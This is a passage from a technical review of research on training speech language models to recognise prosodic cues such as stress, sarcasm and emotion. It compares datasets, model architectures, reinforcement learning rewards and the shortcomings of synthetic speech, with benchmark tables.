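2. **Speech.** OpenAI's synthesiser read each sentence with asterisks around the words to stress. It made two recordings of each reading, in randomly chosen male or female voices, for a total of four per sentence.
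3. **Checking.** WhiStress listened for the intended stress. Only about 4,500 of the roughly 17,000 recordings passed.
4. **Tasks.** Each recording became four exercises. The model had to name the stressed words from a given transcript, choose the meaning, explain the meaning before choosing, or write a transcript with the stress marked before choosing.

They then fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's parameters. They trained it once on the full set and once more on the checked recordings. They also mixed in ordinary transcription and emotion tasks to preserve the model's existing skills.

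The resulting model, StresSLM, came close to human accuracy:

| | Meaning: StressTest | Meaning: StressPresso | Stressed words (F1): StressTest | Stressed words (F1): StressPresso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio before training | 53.2% | 51.4% | 33.1% | 25.5% |
| StresSLM | 86.2% | 87.6% | 86.9% | 80.6% |
| WhiStress, with GPT-4o for meaning | 83.4% | 79.7% | 88.3% | 83.5% |
| People | 92.6% | 89.6% | – | – |

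StresSLM beat the cascade by six recordings on StressTest, which is effectively a tie, and by 16 on StressPresso, which is more convincing. Both test sets contain human speech, so the model learned more than patterns specific to one speech synthesiser. StresSLM's free-form answers on StressTest scored 3.70 out of 5, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 3.82.

It did much worse at finding stressed words in Expresso, the collection of expressive speech from which StressPresso takes its emotionally neutral clips. Its F1 fell to 59.1%, and WhiStress's fell to 68.9%. Adding emotional speech to Stress-17k might help, since detectors trained on such speech worked well on new emotions.

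Smaller experiments tested the recipe. With the encoder frozen, the model scored 79.3% on StressTest when trained on only the checked recordings and 76.6% when trained on everything. The gap is again six recordings, too few to show that the check improved understanding. Training the encoder as well raised the staged version's score from 78.4% to 83.0%. Without practice in naming stressed words, the model still chose the right meaning 84.4% of the time, but its F1 for naming them fell from 89.3% to 59.9%. Asking a model which word the speaker stressed can therefore underestimate how well it uses the stress.

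Yosha and colleagues found no loss on the two existing skills they tested, transcription and emotion recognition. The word error rate on clear recordings was 2.29%, against 2.31% before training, and on the more varied Common Voice recordings it fell from 11.49% to 10.49%. The base version of Qwen2-Audio, without instruction training, still transcribed clear speech better, with a word error rate of 1.73%. Accuracy on emotion in *Friends* rose from 26.4% to 57.6%. However, the extra exercises included practice in both skills, and the emotion exercises came from the same *Friends* collection as the test. Damage would be more likely in conversation or reasoning, which the comparison does not cover.

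Training on Stress-17k may also lead a model to overinterpret stress. In that dataset, the stress always decides between two meanings, whereas in conversation it often falls in its default position and implies nothing. A developer could test for this by recording plain answers to "What's new?" and counting how often the model infers a contrast.

### Whether training on stress helps with other cues

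Yosha and colleagues tested StresSLM on stress but not on pauses or sarcasm. The closest evidence comes from research on emotion. In *EmotionThinker*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni on about 500 hours of prosody exercises, including Stress-17k. The model's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 71.5% at recognising stress and from 25.8% to 60.3% at classifying intonation, but only from 50.8% to 52.6% on emotion. Learning to describe prosody evidently did little to help the model understand what prosody means.

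Training on stress could make a model worse at detecting phrase boundaries. Speakers lengthen both stressed words and words at the end of a phrase, so a model that has learned to treat long words as stressed might mistake the drawn-out "reviewers" in "professional reviewers and authors" for contrastive stress. Sarcasm would need its own training examples, because the model must reject the literal meaning rather than choose among several literal meanings.

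A broader training set might avoid such narrow learning. In *Beyond Transcription*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a structured description of each clip, with separate fields for the words, the voice and background sounds. One model described the sounds and another arranged the descriptions, so the method needs little human labour. When people checked 400 samples, most fields were more than 95% accurate.

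The trained model scored 55.7% on the perception questions of MMSU, a test of spoken language understanding, compared with 44.8% for the best rival of similar size. Its reasoning score, 77.4%, was almost level with the best. However, it used a newer encoder than some of its rivals, so the descriptions may not explain all of its lead. The descriptions also have only one prosody field per clip, which combines pace, intonation and rhythm, so they are a poor way to teach a model where a stress or pause falls.

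### Adding prosody vectors to the transcript

Words describe a voice only coarsely. TextPro-SLM, the May 2026 system in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, gives the language model both the transcript and vectors that represent the prosody. A modified Whisper produces the transcript and saves an internal state from the middle of its decoder for each token. The system is also trained to rebuild the spectrogram from the tokens and these states.

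This made pitch easier to recover. A small classifier that sorted pitch into ten bands was right 50% of the time using the new states and 34% of the time using ordinary Whisper's states.

The system then compresses the states and passes them to Qwen2.5 in one of two ways:

- **Prepending** averages them over the whole utterance and places a single vector before the transcript.
- **Interleaving** places one averaged vector before every five text tokens.

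The table compares both with two 2025 models. The gap is the difference between a system's score on spoken questions and its underlying language model's score on the same questions in writing.

| | Gap (points) | Emotion | Gender | Age | Accent | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextPro-SLM 7B, prepending | 0.7 | 60.5% | 88.6% | 64.9% | 45.1% | 64.8% |
| TextPro-SLM 7B, interleaving | 1.1 | 57.7% | 88.8% | 66.7% | 50.2% | 65.8% |
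| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.1 | 54.8% | 89.8% | 44.8% | 45.3% | 58.7% |
| Kimi-Audio | 3.5 | 61.1% | 75.9% | 60.5% | 31.2% | 57.2% |

TextPro-SLM answered spoken questions almost as well as its language model answered written ones. An ordinary cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B had a gap of 4.3 points between spoken and written questions.

The evidence on prosody is weaker. Three of the four tasks test gender, age and accent, which are traits of the speaker that hardly change from one sentence to the next. Only the emotion task concerns how someone said something, and on that task Kimi-Audio did slightly better, and interleaving did worse than a single vector. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* doesn't test stress, pauses or sarcasm.

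Both methods also seem too coarse to capture stress. Even with interleaving, "I didn't take your book" would get only one or two vectors, so stressing a different word might barely change them. The encoder already produces a state for every token, so a natural next experiment would be to pass on all of these states.

The system needed about 1,000 hours of audio to train the encoder and a similar amount for the language model, which is little for the field. Both stages mattered, since the average score over the four tasks fell from 64.8% to 53.2% without the spectrogram objective and to 35.0% without training the language model on such tasks. Homophones remain as much of a problem as in an ordinary cascade.

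### Rewarding answers that use the sound

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Chen and colleagues propose this as a remedy for the false alarms they found in sarcasm detection, citing EmotionThinker as a precedent.

For that system, Wang and colleagues first annotated 35,000 emotional recordings. Software labelled the pitch, energy, speed and contour, and WhiStress marked the stressed words. GPT-4o then received the labels, the transcript and the correct emotion, and wrote step-by-step reasoning that appeared to lead to that emotion.

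After the prosody exercises, they trained the model on 30,000 of the recordings with this reward:

reward = 0.3 × format + 1.0 × correct emotion + 0.5 × τ × quality of the explanation

A smaller audio model scored the explanations, partly on whether they described the voice accurately. The weight τ is normally 1, but it shrinks to e^(c − w) when the average explanation score of a group's wrong answers, w, is higher than that of its right answers, c. This limits how much a wrong answer can gain from a persuasive explanation.

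| Training | Emotion accuracy | Explanation, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prosody exercises only | 52.6% | 3.41 |
| Then fine-tuning on the written explanations | 53.9% | 3.78 |
| Or reinforcement learning for format and correct emotion | 62.9% | 3.45 |
| Or reinforcement learning with the full reward | 68.9% | 3.98 |

Rewarding correct answers accounted for 10.3 of the 16.3 points gained after the prosody exercises. Accuracy reached 66.7% with an untrained judge of explanations, so training the judge added only about two points.

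The model earns the reward for naming the correct emotion even if it inferred the emotion from the words, so higher accuracy doesn't prove that it relies more on the voice. The largest gain, from 45.7% to 77.7%, was on IEMOCAP, which also supplied training data and whose words can reveal the emotion. RAVDESS is a better test because its actors repeat the same neutral sentences. The model had not trained on RAVDESS, and its accuracy there was 71.6%, up from 64.8% for the original Qwen2.5-Omni. Chen and colleagues write that the method doesn't sacrifice performance on text, but Wang and colleagues tested it only on emotion, explanations and the recognition of prosody.

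In *SarcasmReasoner*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to sarcasm. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni on explanations from the larger Qwen3-Omni, then rewarded it for correct answers and for citing evidence that was actually in the clip. The model's F1 score, averaged over sarcastic and sincere clips, rose by 17.5 points to 72.1% in English and by 24.9 points to 77.1% in Mandarin.

However, the model also received video, and the human raters saw it use evidence better mainly when it wrote about the picture. The reward for acoustic evidence is also doubtful, because Li and colleagues derived it from the judgments of two audio models, one of which, Phi-4-Multimodal, performed at chance on StressTest. The explanations came from Qwen3-Omni, which tends to mistake lively, sincere speech for sarcasm, and a student model could learn that habit from explanations that happened to reach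 the right answer.

Training a model to reason about the voice can also fail to improve how it responds. In *Thinking in Depth, Speaking Directly* (2026), fine-tuning on written reasoning made a model better at recognising vocal cues and more likely to mention them explicitly in its replies, but worse at using them to decide how to respond. *Audio-DeepThinker* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning and raised Qwen3-Omni's score on perceiving speech sounds, stress and prosody by 4.2 points, but its overall MMSU score by only 0.4.

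A stricter reward could work like minimal-pair scoring, with the model rewarded only when it interprets both recordings correctly. Both Billa and Chen et al. recommend training on recordings that share a transcript but differ in prosody, though neither tests this. Stress-17k already has this structure, which may explain much of its success.

### When synthetic speech lacks the cue

Such pairs rarely occur in existing recordings, so developers synthesise them, and the synthesiser may not produce the difference they need. Turetzky and colleagues measured how often this happens with their 113 two-context sentences, a benchmark called CAST. They gave synthesisers the sentence alone, the sentence with its context, or the sentence with the word to stress marked, and had WhiStress check the result:

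| | Right word stressed | Right word stressed, rival word not | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 3, sentence alone | 32.3% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| CosyVoice 3, context as an instruction | 32.3% | 23.0% | 0.9% |
| CosyVoice 3, word marked | 52.2% | 40.3% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini-TTS, context as an instruction | 35.4% | 26.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini-TTS, word marked | 51.8% | 43.8% | 11.5% |

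Context made no clear difference to any synthesiser, although a text model can usually infer the right word from it. Even when the word was marked, GPT-4o-mini-TTS produced a usable pair only 11.5% of the time. It succeeded on 43.8% of individual recordings, so if its successes had been independent, 19% of pairs (0.438²) would have been usable. The shortfall suggests that it kept favouring one word in each sentence.

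WhiStress agrees only modestly with listeners about synthetic speech, so some of these failures may be WhiStress's own errors. *ProsodyLM* (2025) reports better results from a different measure. In 40 corrections such as "No, I said Isabella pushed the chair forcefully!", its model gave words a higher pitch on average when they were being corrected, and lowered the pitch afterwards. But an average can hide many individual failures, and a training set needs correct stress in every recording.

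Automatic checking helps, but the training set then depends on which kinds of stress the detector can recognize. WhiStress, the detector used for Stress-17k, was trained on synthetic speech and then used to select synthetic speech for training another model. If it misses stress marked mainly by pitch, as Turetzky and colleagues suspect, it will filter those examples out of the training set.

For sarcasm, both steps are harder. In *Modeling Sarcastic Speech* (2025), listeners gave the best synthetic system 3.8 for sounding sarcastic but only 2.7 for naturalness, on scales that normally run from 1 to 5. *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026) found that a foundation model's sarcasm scores depended mainly on speaking rate, with slower speech scoring higher. If a developer used that model to filter training data, the next model could learn to treat slow speech as sarcastic.
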